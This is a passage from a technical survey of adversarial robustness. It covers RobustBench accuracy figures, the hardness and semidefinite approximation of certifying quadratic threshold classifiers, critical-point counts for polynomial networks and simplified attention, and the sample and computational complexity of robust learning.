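The most widely used public comparison is RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. Bunzel reported in July 2026 that the leaderboard's newest model dated from 2024. The top network has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and an accuracy under attack of 73.71%, and its training used 300 million additional synthetic images. The table shows the decomposition for this network and three others from the leaderboard. MixedNUTS combines a robust network with a more accurate, non-robust one.

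| Network | Standard error | Gap | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.2% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Adversarial training (2018) | 12.9% | 43.1% | 56.0% |
| MixedNUTS (2024) | 4.8% | 25.5% | 30.3% |
| Top of the leaderboard (2024) | 6.3% | 20.0% | 26.3% |

Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so the gaps and robust errors are lower bounds for these test images. For example, the second network on the leaderboard reached 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack lowered this to 73.10%.

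Between 2018 and 2024, the standard error of the best adversarially trained networks fell by half, and their robust error fell by more than half. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the 2018 figures reflected a fundamental limit. Choosing among the 2024 networks still involves a tradeoff, since MixedNUTS is 1.5 points more accurate than the leader on clean inputs but 4 points less accurate under attack.

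The standardly trained network in the table is also less accurate than the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with these classifiers. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under l-infinity attack average 93.65%, almost 6 points less. Part of that difference comes from different network designs. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of identical design, which was possible for 41 of the 98 models, the robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate, but this average includes many older and weaker models.

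Harder benchmarks show larger losses. On CIFAR-100 at the same radius, the top RobustBench entry has 75.22% accuracy on clean inputs and 42.66% under attack, while Bunzel gives 96.08% as the best ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet at half that radius, 4/255, Bunzel lists the most robust model at 78.80% on clean inputs and 62.12% under attack, compared with a best ordinary accuracy of 91.0%.

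## Quadratic and higher-degree threshold functions, where certification is hard

Exactly certifying quadratic threshold functions under l-infinity perturbations is NP-hard, unlike certifying halfspaces, but a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the margin to within a factor that grows very slowly with the dimension.

### Certification as maximising a polynomial

Checking a threshold function sgn(g) at a labelled point (x, y) means finding the most damaging score in the ball. For a polynomial g, let

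h(z) = -y·g(x + z).

For fixed x and y, h is a polynomial in z of the same degree as g. Ignoring ties, the point passes exactly when the maximum of h over the l-infinity ball (a box) is negative.

Awasthi and colleagues use this to reduce attack and certification to one optimisation task. Suppose an algorithm searches a larger box of radius gamma·delta and always returns a point z where h(z) is at least the maximum of h over the smaller box of radius delta. If h(z) is positive, z is a counterexample within gamma·delta. If h(z) is negative, the maximum over the smaller box is also negative, so the original point is robust at radius delta.

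Most approximation algorithms instead return a point inside the original box whose value may be somewhat below the maximum, which is no use when only the sign of h matters. For example, let h(z) = q(z) - 10, where q has a maximum of 11 on the box. An algorithm that guarantees 90% of the maximum of q may return a z with q(z) = 9.9. Then h(z) = -0.1, and the algorithm has missed a counterexample.

### The reduction from quadratic programming

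In the version of quadratic programming that matters here, we are given a number aᵢⱼ for each pair of coordinates and must choose signs s₁, …, sₙ, each +1 or -1, to maximize the sum of all the terms aᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ.

An exact certifier for quadratic threshold functions could solve this problem. Give it the classifier

sgn(K - Σ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ),

where K is a positive constant, and ask whether the origin, with label +1, is robust at delta = 1. If all coordinates but one stay fixed, the sum is linear in the remaining one, so moving that coordinate to one end of its range won't lower the sum. Doing this for each coordinate in turn leads from any point of the box to a corner where the sum is at least as large. The corners are exactly the sign vectors, so the origin fails exactly when some choice of signs gives a sum above K. Repeating the question for different values of K finds the maximum.

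Quadratic programming is NP-hard because it includes max-cut, the standard NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Set aᵢⱼ = -1 if an edge joins vertices i and j, and 0 otherwise. Each edge then adds 1 to the sum if its ends have different signs and subtracts 1 if they have the same sign, so the signs that maximize the sum give a maximum cut. Certification is therefore NP-hard even at a single point, the origin, and even for scores that have no linear or squared terms and whose coefficients, apart from the constant, are all 0 or 1.

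Approximate certification is also hard. *On non-approximability for quadratic programs* (Arora, Berger and colleagues, 2005) reports that approximating the maximum of a quadratic program within any constant factor below 13/11 is NP-hard. Multiplying every coordinate by gamma multiplies each product of two coordinates by gamma², so a certification algorithm with approximation factor gamma would approximate quadratic programming within gamma². Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time certification algorithm can have a gamma below √(13/11), about 1.087.

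Arora and colleagues also prove that approximating the maximum within a factor of (log n)^c, for some constant c > 0, is quasi-NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for this would solve every problem in NP in quasi-polynomial time, such as n^(log n) steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but far slower than 2ⁿ. Most researchers doubt that this is possible. If it is impossible, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, then no constant gamma is achievable in polynomial time.

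### Three certificates for one small example

The max-cut classifier for a triangle,

sgn(1.2 + z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₁z₃),

is the earlier three-coordinate example with 1.2 in place of 1. At the origin, with label +1, its lowest score in the box is therefore 1.2 - delta², and the true margin is √1.2, or about 1.095. For the other certificates it helps to rewrite the sum of the products:

z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₁z₃ = ½[(z₁ + z₂ + z₃)² - (z₁² + z₂² + z₃²)].

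A semidefinite relaxation replaces the three numbers with three vectors of length at most delta and each product of numbers with an inner product of vectors. The identity still holds, but three vectors of length delta can sum to zero, which is impossible for three numbers that are each delta or -delta. The vectors do this when they point 120 degrees apart in a plane, and their inner products then add up to ½(0 - 3·delta²) = -1.5·delta². Numbers are the special case of vectors that all lie on one line, so the true score can't fall below the lowest value that vectors achieve. The relaxation therefore proves that the score is at least 1.2 - 1.5·delta², which certifies the origin up to delta = √0.8, or about 0.894.

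A cruder certificate bounds each product separately by -delta², as if all three pairs could have opposite signs at once. It guarantees a score of at least 1.2 - 3·delta², so it certifies the origin up to delta = √0.4, or about 0.632. The local Lipschitz bound described earlier is even weaker, because the l1 norm of the gradient can reach 6·delta inside the box.

| Method | Guaranteed lowest score | Certified radius |
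|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 1.2 - delta² | 1.095 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 1.2 - 1.5·delta² | 0.894 |
| Each product separately | 1.2 - 3·delta² | 0.632 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | 1.2 - 6·delta² | 0.447 |

The advantage of the semidefinite relaxation over bounding each product separately can grow with the number of coordinates. Suppose the score is a constant plus the products of all pairs among 100 coordinates. In the worst case, half the coordinates are delta and half are -delta, so the coordinates sum to zero and the products sum to -50·delta². The relaxation replaces the coordinates with vectors, which can also at best sum to zero, so its bound is exact. Bounding the 4,950 products separately gives -4,950·delta² and a certified radius about ten times too small.

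Requiring the three inner products to sum to at least -delta² would repair the three-coordinate case. The products of the coordinates satisfy this requirement at every corner. With five coordinates and all ten products, however, imposing it on every triple makes no difference. The true minimum is -2·delta², but five evenly spread vectors have inner products of -delta²/4, which meet the requirement for every triple and sum to -2.5·delta².

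### The algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues

For a general quadratic score, Awasthi and colleagues write h as

h(z) = Σ Aᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ bᵢzᵢ + c

and combine a semidefinite relaxation with a random step that turns the vectors back into numbers.

1. Replace each zᵢ with a vector uᵢ of length at most delta, and introduce one more vector u₀ of length 1, which stands for the number 1.
2. Choose the vectors that maximise Σ Aᵢⱼ(uᵢ·uⱼ) + Σ bᵢ(uᵢ·u₀) + c. If the maximum is negative, certify the point at radius delta and stop.
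3. Otherwise, split each uᵢ into its component along u₀, of size pᵢ = uᵢ·u₀, and the remainder vᵢ, which is perpendicular to u₀. Draw a vector ζ whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and set tᵢ = pᵢ + vᵢ·ζ.
4. Repeat step 3 with fresh draws of ζ and keep the t with the highest value of h.

Step 2 is a semidefinite programme. Its unknowns are the inner products uᵢ·uⱼ, and a matrix is a table of inner products exactly when it is positive semidefinite. The objective and the length limits are linear in these unknowns, and a polynomial-time algorithm can solve such programmes to any accuracy. Without this change of unknowns, the problem would be the original NP-hard one. Any allowed perturbation z corresponds to the vectors uᵢ = zᵢu₀, which give the same value of h, so the programme's maximum is at least the true one. A negative maximum therefore proves robustness,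 and the certificate involves no randomness.

The rounding in step 3 preserves the value of h on average. The Gaussian part has mean 0, so the average of tᵢ is pᵢ, which equals uᵢ·u₀. For a product tᵢtⱼ, the cross terms average to 0, and the average of (vᵢ·ζ)(vⱼ·ζ) is vᵢ·vⱼ because the coordinates of ζ are independent with variance 1. Therefore

average of tᵢtⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + vᵢ·vⱼ = uᵢ·uⱼ.

This also holds for squares, where i = j. Each term of h averages to the corresponding term in the semidefinite programme, so the average of h(t) equals the programme's maximum, which is at least the true maximum of h over the box.

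The drawback is that t can leave the box. Each vᵢ·ζ is a Gaussian with standard deviation at most delta. A single Gaussian is seldom more than two or three standard deviations from its mean, but the largest of n Gaussians is typically about √(2·ln n) standard deviations away, which is 3.7 for n = 784. For 784 coordinates, a Gaussian tail bound shows that all of them stay within 5·delta with probability at least 99%. In general, the box has to grow by a factor of order √(log n).

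It remains to show that a draw reaches the average reasonably often, because a few rare, enormous values could account for the average. Awasthi and colleagues rule this out with hypercontractivity, a property of low-degree polynomials of Gaussian variables. It implies that h(t) is at least its average with some fixed probability that doesn't depend on n. A number of draws proportional to log(1/η) is therefore enough to push the chance of failure below η.

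In the triangle example at delta = 1, the lowest score in the relaxation is 1.2 - 1.5 = -0.3, so step 2 produces no certificate. Because the score has no linear terms, the three vectors can all be perpendicular to u₀. In their own plane, they can be (1, 0), (-0.5, 0.87) and (-0.5, -0.87). If the Gaussian draw is ζ = (1.5, 0), the rounded point is (1.5, -0.75, -0.75), with a score of about -0.49. This point is a counterexample at distance 1.5, although the origin is robust at delta = 1. Over many draws, the average score is -0.3, the same as in the relaxation. About 45% of draws give a negative score, and 37% give a score of -0.3 or lower.

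The theorem covers every degree-2 threshold function and every point. With probability at least 1 - η, the algorithm either finds a counterexample within gamma·delta, where gamma = C·√(log n) for some constant C, or certifies the point at radius delta. If the margin is below delta, no certificate exists, so the algorithm must find a counterexample. It must certify the point if the margin is above gamma·delta, because there is no counterexample within that distance. If the margin is between these two radii, either outcome is possible, as in the triangle example. Running the algorithm at several radii therefore locates the margin to within a factor of about gamma.

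Awasthi and colleagues also use the algorithm as a subroutine for learning robust classifiers, and they adapt the relaxation to two-layer neural networks.

### Why a better factor is unlikely

For a score with no linear terms at the point in question, the loss has an explicit bound. According to *Symmetric Grothendieck inequality* (2020), the semidefinite maximum of a quadratic over the unit box is at most 2·log n times the true maximum when n is above 60. With natural logarithms, this factor is 13.3 for n = 784. The certified radius is smaller than the true margin by at most the square root of this factor, so it is at least the true margin divided by 3.7.

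Awasthi and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that anyone will improve on √(log n). Achieving a smaller gamma, even just for scores without linear or squared terms, would mean approximating quadratic programming by a factor better than log n, which they describe as a major open problem. For some known quadratics, the semidefinite maximum exceeds the true one by a factor of order log n, so a sharper analysis of this relaxation can't give a smaller gamma. These examples don't rule out a different algorithm that does better. The quasi-NP-hardness result applies to all algorithms, but only up to (log n)^c, which may be much smaller than log n because c is unspecified.

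A factor of √(log n) is mild for a high-dimensional problem. Going from 784 inputs to 150,528, the number in a 224 by 224 pixel color photograph, raises √(ln n) only from 2.6 to 3.5. But the radii in adversarial robustness are already small, so certifying 2/255 when the true margin is 8/255 is a substantial loss. The bound is for the worst case, though, and the relaxation is exact on scores like the one with 100 coordinates.

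### The same question in the l2 and l1 norms

Under l2 perturbations, certifying a quadratic threshold function takes only polynomial time. It amounts to minimising a quadratic over an l2 ball, which is known as the trust-region problem.

It is easier than the box problem because rotating the coordinate axes leaves a ball unchanged. Pointing the axes along the eigenvectors of the quadratic part removes all the products between different coordinates, and the score becomes

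c + Σ (λᵢtᵢ² + βᵢtᵢ), subject to Σ tᵢ² ≤ delta²,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. The same rotation would tilt a box, and its limits would then link the new coordinates to one another. In the ball, a single constraint links them, so a single Lagrange multiplier μ ≥ 0 is enough. At the minimum, every λᵢ + μ is at least 0, and if they are all positive then

tᵢ = -βᵢ / (2(λᵢ + μ)).

Raising μ shortens t, so bisection finds the μ at which t has length delta. If t has length at most delta at μ = 0, the minimum lies inside the ball. If βᵢ is zero for the lowest eigenvalue, reaching the surface may also require a step along that eigenvalue's axis. The computation needs one eigenvalue decomposition, which takes on the order of n³ operations, and a search over μ.

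In the triangle example, the quadratic part has eigenvalue 1 in the direction (1, 1, 1) and -1/2 in every direction perpendicular to it. The lowest score in the l2 ball is 1.2 - delta²/2, so the l2 margin is √2.4, or about 1.549. The boundary point (1.095, -1.095, 0) is at this distance and is also a nearest boundary point in the l-infinity norm.

An exact l2 margin also gives a certificate for l-infinity perturbations, because the box of radius delta fits inside the l2 ball of radius delta·√n. For the triangle, this certifies a radius of 1.549/√3 = 0.894, the same as the semidefinite relaxation does. In general, this method can lose a factor of up to √n, which is 28 for 784 inputs, while the relaxation loses a factor of at most 3.7 on scores without linear terms.

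Exact certification of quadratic threshold functions is also NP-hard for the l1 norm, so l2 is the only one of the three norms for which it is easy. The proof uses a theorem of Motzkin and Straus about the largest clique in a graph, meaning the largest set of vertices that all have edges to one another. If that clique has k vertices, then the sum Σ xᵢxⱼ over the graph's edges has maximum ½(1 - 1/k) when x₁, …, xₙ are nonnegative and sum to 1. Allowing negative values doesn't increase the maximum, because every coefficient is positive, so this is also the maximum over the l1 ball of radius 1. The classifier sgn(K - Σ xᵢxⱼ) is therefore robust at the origin at l1 radius 1 exactly when ½(1 - 1/k) ≤ K. Being able to decide this for every K would determine k, which is NP-hard to find.

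### What changes at degree 3

At degree 3, the l2 norm loses this advantage. To see why, give each vertex of a graph a coordinate xᵢ and each edge a coordinate wᵢⱼ, and consider the cubic classifier

sgn(K - Σ xᵢxⱼwᵢⱼ),

with the sum over all edges. For any fixed values of the xᵢ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the best wᵢⱼ, and what remains is the problem of Motzkin and Straus with xᵢ² in place of xᵢ. The maximum of the sum over the l2 ball of radius 1 works out as

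√(2/27)·√(1 - 1/k).

This is 0.192 if the graph has edges but no triangle, and 0.222 if its largest clique is a triangle. With K = 0.2, the origin is therefore robust at radius 1 exactly when the graph has no triangle. Triangles are easy to find, but with a larger K, robustness depends on whether the graph has larger cliques, and an exact certifier would solve an NP-hard problem.

Under l-infinity perturbations, exact certification is NP-hard for degree 2 and higher. At degree 3, the approximation guarantee is also lost. Gaussian rounding works for quadratics because a Gaussian's means and covariances can be set to match the solution of the semidefinite programme, but these also determine the average of any product of three coordinates. For example, if all the means are zero, the average of tᵢtⱼtₖ is always zero, whatever value the cubic term should have, so the rounded score no longer has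 the right average.

Awasthi and colleagues leave the problem open for general degrees. They note that algorithms for approximately maximising higher-degree polynomials exist, but only for homogeneous ones, whose terms all have the same degree. For a homogeneous polynomial of degree d, multiplying z by gamma multiplies the value by gamma^d, so enlarging the radius can make up for a low value. The polynomial h usually has lower-degree terms too, because it describes the score around x rather than around the origin. Enlarging z can then lower the value. For instance, z - z² reaches its maximum of 1/4 at z = 1/2, and doubling z reduces it to 0.

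### Counting the candidates for the nearest boundary point

Alexandr and colleagues instead study how much algebra it takes to find the exact l2 margin. Let p be the point on the boundary g = 0 nearest to x. If the boundary is smooth at p, the line from x to p meets it at a right angle, so p - x is a multiple of the gradient of g at p. This condition and g(p) = 0 give n + 1 polynomial equations in n + 1 unknowns, the coordinates of p and the multiple. The solutions are the critical points of the distance, which include local minima, local maxima and saddle points as well as the nearest point. Finding all of them gives the margin, which is the shortest distance from x to a real solution.

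Homotopy continuation is a method for finding them all. It starts from a simple system with known solutions and gradually deforms it into the target system, following each solution as it moves. To solve x³ - 4x² + 8x - 8 = 0, for example, it can start from x³ - 1 = 0 and follow the three cube roots of 1 until they arrive at 2, 1 + √3·i and 1 - √3·i. With probability 1, a randomly chosen complex constant in the deformation prevents the paths from colliding.

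The method must also follow solutions with complex coordinates, even though these aren't possible inputs. The number of complex critical points is the same for almost every x, and mathematicians call it the Euclidean distance degree of the boundary. Alexandr and colleagues propose it as a measure of how hard verification is. For a generic boundary of degree D in n dimensions it equals

D·[1 + (D - 1) + (D - 1)² + … + (D - 1)ⁿ⁻¹].

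At degree 2, every term in the brackets is 1, so the total is 2n. At degree 3, each term is twice the previous one, and the total is 3(2ⁿ - 1). With 8 inputs, a quadric has 16 critical points and a cubic has 765. With 784 inputs, the quadric has 1,568 and the cubic has more than 10²³⁶.

Special boundaries have fewer critical points. A circle has 2, the nearest point and the farthest, while a parabola has 3, and an ellipse or a hyperbola usually has 4. In general, if the boundary of a quadratic score has no singular points and its quadratic part has no zero eigenvalue, the count is twice the number of distinct eigenvalues. The triangle example has only two distinct eigenvalues, 1 and -1/2, so its count is 4 instead of 6. (The origin is an exceptional point for this surface, since its nearest boundary points form a whole circle, and homotopy continuation guarantees only to find isolated solutions.)

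A neural network whose units raise their input to the power d also computes a polynomial. If it has one hidden layer of h units, its generic count is the degree-d count with n replaced by min(n, h). The count is smaller when h is less than n because the score then depends on only h combinations of the inputs. Training can also lower the count. Alexandr and colleagues fitted a small quadratic network to data with the pattern of sgn(x₁x₂). Adding a penalty that favors singular boundaries moved the boundary towards a pair of crossing lines and cut the count from 4 to 2.

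They tested the method on networks with 8 inputs, using 160 test points. They had planted a counterexample just inside the l2 ball at 80 of these points, and the method found a counterexample at all 80. Quadratic networks took 0.03 to 0.05 seconds per point and cubic ones 4.5 to 5.8 seconds. Cubic networks with 10 hidden units took slightly less time than those with 6, even though their generic count is 765 rather than 189. This may be because the starting system has more solutions than the final one, so the method spends time on paths that run off to infinity.

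The number of critical points is also an imperfect guide to how hard the problem is. It measures the work of a method that finds all of them, but another method might find the nearest point directly. In linear programming, for example, the feasible region can have exponentially many corners, yet polynomial-time algorithms find the best one. For cubics, the reduction from cliques is stronger evidence of hardness than the large count. The count also concerns only l2 distance, so it stays at 2n for generic quadrics even though certifying them in the l-infinity norm is NP-hard.

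Most of the critical points usually aren't real. For very wide random networks with one hidden layer, Alexandr and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs n, the average number of real critical points grows no faster than d^(n/2), while the number of complex ones grows like dⁿ. With a single input the average is exactly d/√(2d - 1), so a network of degree 50 has on average about 5 real critical points out of 50. Homotopy continuation can't exploit this, because the paths that end at real points can't be identified in advance.

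### Attention modules

Alexandr and colleagues also counted critical points for lightning self-attention, a simplified version of the attention operation that language models use to combine information from different positions in a text. The input is a d × t matrix X with one column for each position. The module computes V·X·(Xᵀ·A·X), where V and A are weight matrices, and a linear layer turns the result into two class scores. Standard attention includes an exponential normalisation, so its scores aren't polynomials. Lightning self-attention omits that step, so every score is a cubic polynomial in the N = d·t inputs, and one can compare the boundary with a generic cubic.

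| Inputs (N) | Count for a generic cubic | Highest count for an attention module | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 | 39 | 87% |
| 6 | 189 | 143 | 76% |
| 8 | 765 | 479 | 63% |
| 9 | 1,533 | 895 | 58% |
| 10 | 3,069 | 1,155 | 38% |

The number of critical points depends on the shape of the input as well as its size. With 10 inputs, two positions of five numbers each give up to 1,155 critical points, while five positions of two numbers each give at most 117. The rank of the weight matrices also has a large effect. If A has rank 1 and the module outputs one number per position, the count with 10 inputs is between 7 and 20. For a single position, the count stays at 12 however many numbers describe that position, because the boundary depends on only a few combinations of them.

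These counts are numerical results, not proofs. They cover only modules with at most 10 inputs, and the search for critical points stopped when it no longer found new ones. The structure of attention clearly lowers the count, but the highest count still grows 30-fold between 4 and 10 inputs, compared with 68-fold for generic cubics. The counts stopped growing as inputs were added only for modules with low-rank weights.

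## Learning a threshold function with low robust error

Finding a classifier with low robust error can take a lot of computing time even when it requires few labelled examples. Awasthi and colleagues mention tasks, built by Bubeck and others from cryptographic assumptions, in which a moderate number of examples determines a robust classifier but no polynomial-time algorithm can find one.

A learner is an algorithm that takes examples drawn from D and outputs a classifier. A proper learner for a class always outputs a member of that class. An improper learner may output a classifier outside the class, such as a polynomial threshold function (PTF) when the class consists of halfspaces.

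### How many examples it takes

The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. Robust error depends on which labelled points pass the robustness test. The adversarial VC dimension, which Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal introduced in 2018, is the size of the largest set of labelled points on which the class can produce every pattern of passes and failures. For halfspaces in n dimensions, it is at most n + 1 in any norm and at any radius, and n + 1 is also their ordinary VC dimension.

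Linear algebra explains why. Write u = (y·x, y) for a labelled point and v = (w, b) for a halfspace, so that the score margin is v·u. Counting ties as failures, the point passes if v·u > delta·‖w‖\*. The vectors u have n + 1 coordinates, so for any n + 2 labelled points there are numbers aᵢ, not all zero, with Σ aᵢuᵢ = 0. Reversing all their signs if necessary makes their sum at least 0, and then at least one of them is positive. Suppose some halfspace passes at exactly the points where aᵢ is positive. Then

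Σ aᵢ(v·uᵢ) > delta·‖w‖\*·Σ aᵢ ≥ 0.

But the left-hand side equals v·Σ aᵢuᵢ, which is 0. No halfspace can produce this pattern, so the dimension is at most n + 1.

Montasser and colleagues conclude that a number of examples proportional to (n + log(1/η))/ε² is enough for the empirical robust error of every halfspace to be within ε of its true robust error, with probability at least 1 - η. Standard error requires the same number of examples, up to constants.

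Awasthi and colleagues extend the bound to PTFs by treating them as halfspaces in a higher-dimensional space. This step needs more justification than they give, because the halfspace result assumes that every point has the same convex set of perturbations, which isn't true of the curved patches described earlier. Quantifier elimination, a standard tool of real algebraic geometry, does give a bound that is polynomial in n for each fixed degree, so their conclusions about polynomial-time learning still hold.

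### A task where robustness needs more data

The halfspace bound is for the worst-case distribution. On an easier distribution, ordinary learning can need far fewer examples than robust learning. According to Awasthi and colleagues, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) constructed a linear classification task in which one example is enough for low standard error, but low robust error requires a large training set.

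A Gaussian example shows how this can happen. Let x have n = 10,000 coordinates, where coordinate i has mean y·μᵢ and standard deviation 6. The μᵢ are drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the learner doesn't know them. A natural learner uses the average of y·x over its examples as the weights w. The table gives approximate errors for l-infinity perturbations.

| Examples | Standard error | Robust error at delta = 0.5 |
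|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | under 0.001% | 91% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 13% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | under 0.1% |

With one example, each weight is mostly noise. The noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up 10,000 coordinates, so the average score margin is still about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 3,650. But the adversary can lower the score margin by delta times the l1 norm of w, and the noise doesn't cancel there because the norm adds absolute values. The norm is about 48,500, compared with 8,000 for the true means, so at delta = 0.5 the adversary can lower the margin by about 24,000.

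If the standard deviation grows as 0.6·n^(1/4), one example remains enough for a standard error of about 0.3%, but the number needed for robustness grows like √n. At 100 million coordinates, averaging needs about 680 examples just to bring the robust error down to 50%.

No learner can reduce this growth by more than a logarithmic factor. After m examples, the best estimate of each μᵢ is close to 0 because the noise is so large. If all these estimates are smaller than delta, the adversary can subtract y times the estimate from each coordinate of a new point. The perturbed point then has the same distribution for both labels, given what the learner knows, so any classifier is wrong half the time. The attack works as long as m is below roughly delta²·σ²/(2·ln n), where σ is the standard deviation. With 100 million coordinates and delta = 0.5, no learner with 20 examples can get its robust error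 much below 50%, on average over the possible means.

The result depends on the kind of noise. Schmidt and colleagues also found cases where a nonlinear classifier needs less data. For instance, if every coordinate is +1 or -1 and delta is below 1, a classifier can first replace each coordinate by its sign, which removes the perturbation.

### Classes with no proper robust learner

For general classes, the adversarial VC dimension can be infinite even when the ordinary one is small. In *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser (2023) shows that a finite ordinary VC dimension is enough for robust learning if the learner may be improper. For some classes and perturbation sets, no proper learner succeeds with any amount of data. Montasser and colleagues note that the number of examples in the known guarantee for improper learners may be exponential in the VC dimension.

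*Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) shows that proper learning can fail even for halfspaces whose boundary lies within a fixed distance W of the origin. The argument uses a sphere around the origin of radius slightly above W. Every halfspace in the class labels part of this sphere +1, though possibly only a small cap.

The construction uses 3m points, all labelled -1, and divides the sphere into patches, one for each choice of m points. The adversary can move a point to any patch whose m points include it. Any halfspace the learner outputs labels part of some patch +1, so it fails at that patch's m points. For each patch, there is also a halfspace that fails only at those m points, and it has zero robust error when the data come from the other 2m. But a learner with m examples can't tell which unseen points it can get wrong without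 increasing its robust error. For every m, its robust error is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

An improper learner could output the constant function -1, which is correct on all of these points but isn't in the class. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbation sets are unlikely to occur in practice. Halfspaces don't cause this problem when the perturbation sets are balls of a fixed radius.

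### From certification to learning

A learner with enough examples still has to find a good classifier. Awasthi and colleagues study this in the realizable case, where some PTF of degree d has zero delta-robust error. An algorithm gamma-approximately robustly learns the degree-d PTFs if, for every such distribution and any ε and η, it takes polynomially many examples, runs in polynomial time, and with probability at least 1 - η outputs a degree-d PTF f with

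(delta/gamma)-robust error of f ≤ ε.

For example, if gamma = 5 and some quadratic classifier has zero robust error on the data at radius 0.1, the learning algorithm would output a quadratic classifier with low robust error at radius 0.02.

Their algorithm relies on the fact that the value of a polynomial at a fixed point is linear in its coefficients. The requirement that g give the label yᵢ to the single point xᵢ + z is therefore a linear inequality in the coefficients of g. Robustness on the training set imposes one such inequality for every training point and every z in the box. There are infinitely many of them, but the polynomials that satisfy them all form a convex set. Awasthi and colleagues write the problem as a convex programme whose unknowns are the coefficients of g and a number rᵢ for each training point:

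- yᵢ·g(xᵢ) > rᵢ
- rᵢ ≥ yᵢ·(g(xᵢ) - g(xᵢ + z)) for every z with ‖z‖∞ ≤ delta

Here rᵢ limits how far the score margin can fall inside the box. The score margin starts above rᵢ, so it stays positive.

The ellipsoid method can solve such a programme without listing the constraints. It maintains an ellipsoid known to contain a solution and tests the centre. If the centre violates a constraint, that constraint rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the method encloses the rest in a smaller one. It needs only a separation oracle, a routine that finds a violated constraint if one exists. Certification provides this oracle, because a counterexample at a training point is a violated constraint.

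Suppose, for example, that the current candidate is x₁ + x₂ - 1, that (2, 0) is a training point with label +1, and that delta is 0.6. The lowest score in the box is -0.2, at (1.4, -0.6). Every halfspace w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b that is robust at this training point satisfies

1.4·w₁ - 0.6·w₂ + b ≥ 0,

and the candidate doesn't, so this inequality removes it.

For halfspaces the oracle is exact, so gamma = 1. The l1-norm support vector machine described earlier also works here and needs only a single linear programme, since it finds the largest l-infinity margin. For quadratic scores, the learner runs the semidefinite certification routine at radius delta/gamma, with gamma of order √(log n). Any counterexample the routine finds lies within delta of the training point and identifies a genuine violated constraint, so the cut never removes the target classifier. Otherwise, the routine certifies the point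 at radius delta/gamma. The final polynomial therefore has zero empirical robust error at that radius.

Awasthi and colleagues point out that the same reduction works for other norms. Quadratic scores can be certified in polynomial time under l2 perturbations, so quadratic classifiers can be learned under those perturbations with essentially no loss of radius. Montasser and colleagues prove a version of the reduction for halfspaces under any perturbation sets that allow efficient certification, and suggest it could apply to image rotations and translations.

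A polynomial-time algorithm can still need an impractical amount of data. The guarantee requires a number of examples proportional to Δ/ε², where Δ is the VC dimension. For quadratic classifiers on 784-pixel images, Δ is 308,505, so Δ/ε² is about 3 billion at ε = 0.01. Far fewer examples may be enough on real data.

### Why quadratic classifiers are hard to learn

Without an adversary, PTFs of any fixed degree are learnable in polynomial time in the realizable case, because a linear programme can fit the coefficients. With an l-infinity adversary, exact robust learning becomes hard at degree 2. The hardness of certifying a given quadratic classifier doesn't by itself imply this, because a learner doesn't have to output that classifier. If the only data point is the origin with label +1, the learner can output +1 everywhere. Even with more data, some other quadratic classifier might fit and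 be easy to certify.

Awasthi and colleagues therefore add labelled points that force the learner to use a particular polynomial. They start from the quadratic programming problem of deciding whether p(x) = Σ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ exceeds β at some sign vector. They add a coordinate z, and the intended classifier is sgn(z - p(x)), whose boundary is the surface z = p(x).

To pin the boundary to this surface, they choose random points (x, z) on it, far from the origin. Let s be the vector of signs of the gradient of p at x. Each surface point produces two training points:

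- (x - delta·s, z + delta), with label +1
- (x + delta·s, z - delta), with label -1

The boxes of radius delta around these two points meet only at a corner, the surface point (x, z). Any robust quadratic score is at least 0 inside one box and negative inside the other, so by continuity it is 0 at the corner. By the earlier midpoint argument, the boxes must exclude their boundaries here. Each corner gives a linear equation in the score's unknown coefficients. With more than (n + 1)² random corners, the only solutions are multiples of z - p(x).

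Adding one more training point, (0, delta²·β + delta) with label +1, then resolves the original question. In its box, z can fall to delta²·β while p can rise to delta² times its largest value on the sign vectors. The intended classifier is therefore robust there exactly when p's largest value on the sign vectors is at most β. A polynomial-time algorithm that decided whether any robust quadratic classifier exists would solve an NP-hard problem. Because the construction uses random points, the conclusion that no such algorithm exists depends on NP ≠ RP, which most researchers also believe. RP is a class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time.

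Learning remains hard even if some constant rate of error is allowed. Awasthi and colleagues use n³ copies of the final test point and n³ planted pairs. For large n, a quadratic classifier with a robust error below 1/4 must get both points right in more than (n + 1)² pairs, so it must be the intended classifier. It must also get at least one copy of the test point right, which answers the quadratic programming question. So unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time proper learner can guarantee a robust error below 1/4 at the full radius, even when a perfect quadratic classifier exists. The construction can't rule out learners with a robust error of 1/3 or more, because always outputting +1 is wrong only on the n³ planted points labelled -1, a third of the total.

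### How much radius a learner must give up

The approximate version of the theorem concerns a learner that may lose some radius. Let K be a factor within which quadratic programming is hard to approximate. Given O(n²) labelled points, the theorem states that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish between two cases:

- some quadratic classifier is robust at radius delta at every point;
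- no quadratic classifier is robust at every point, even at a radius of order delta/√K.

A proper learner with a gamma well below √K would distinguish these cases. Arora and colleagues' (log n)^c result also rules out any constant gamma for learning, under the same stronger assumption as for certification. A gap remains between this lower bound and the √(log n) that the algorithm achieves.

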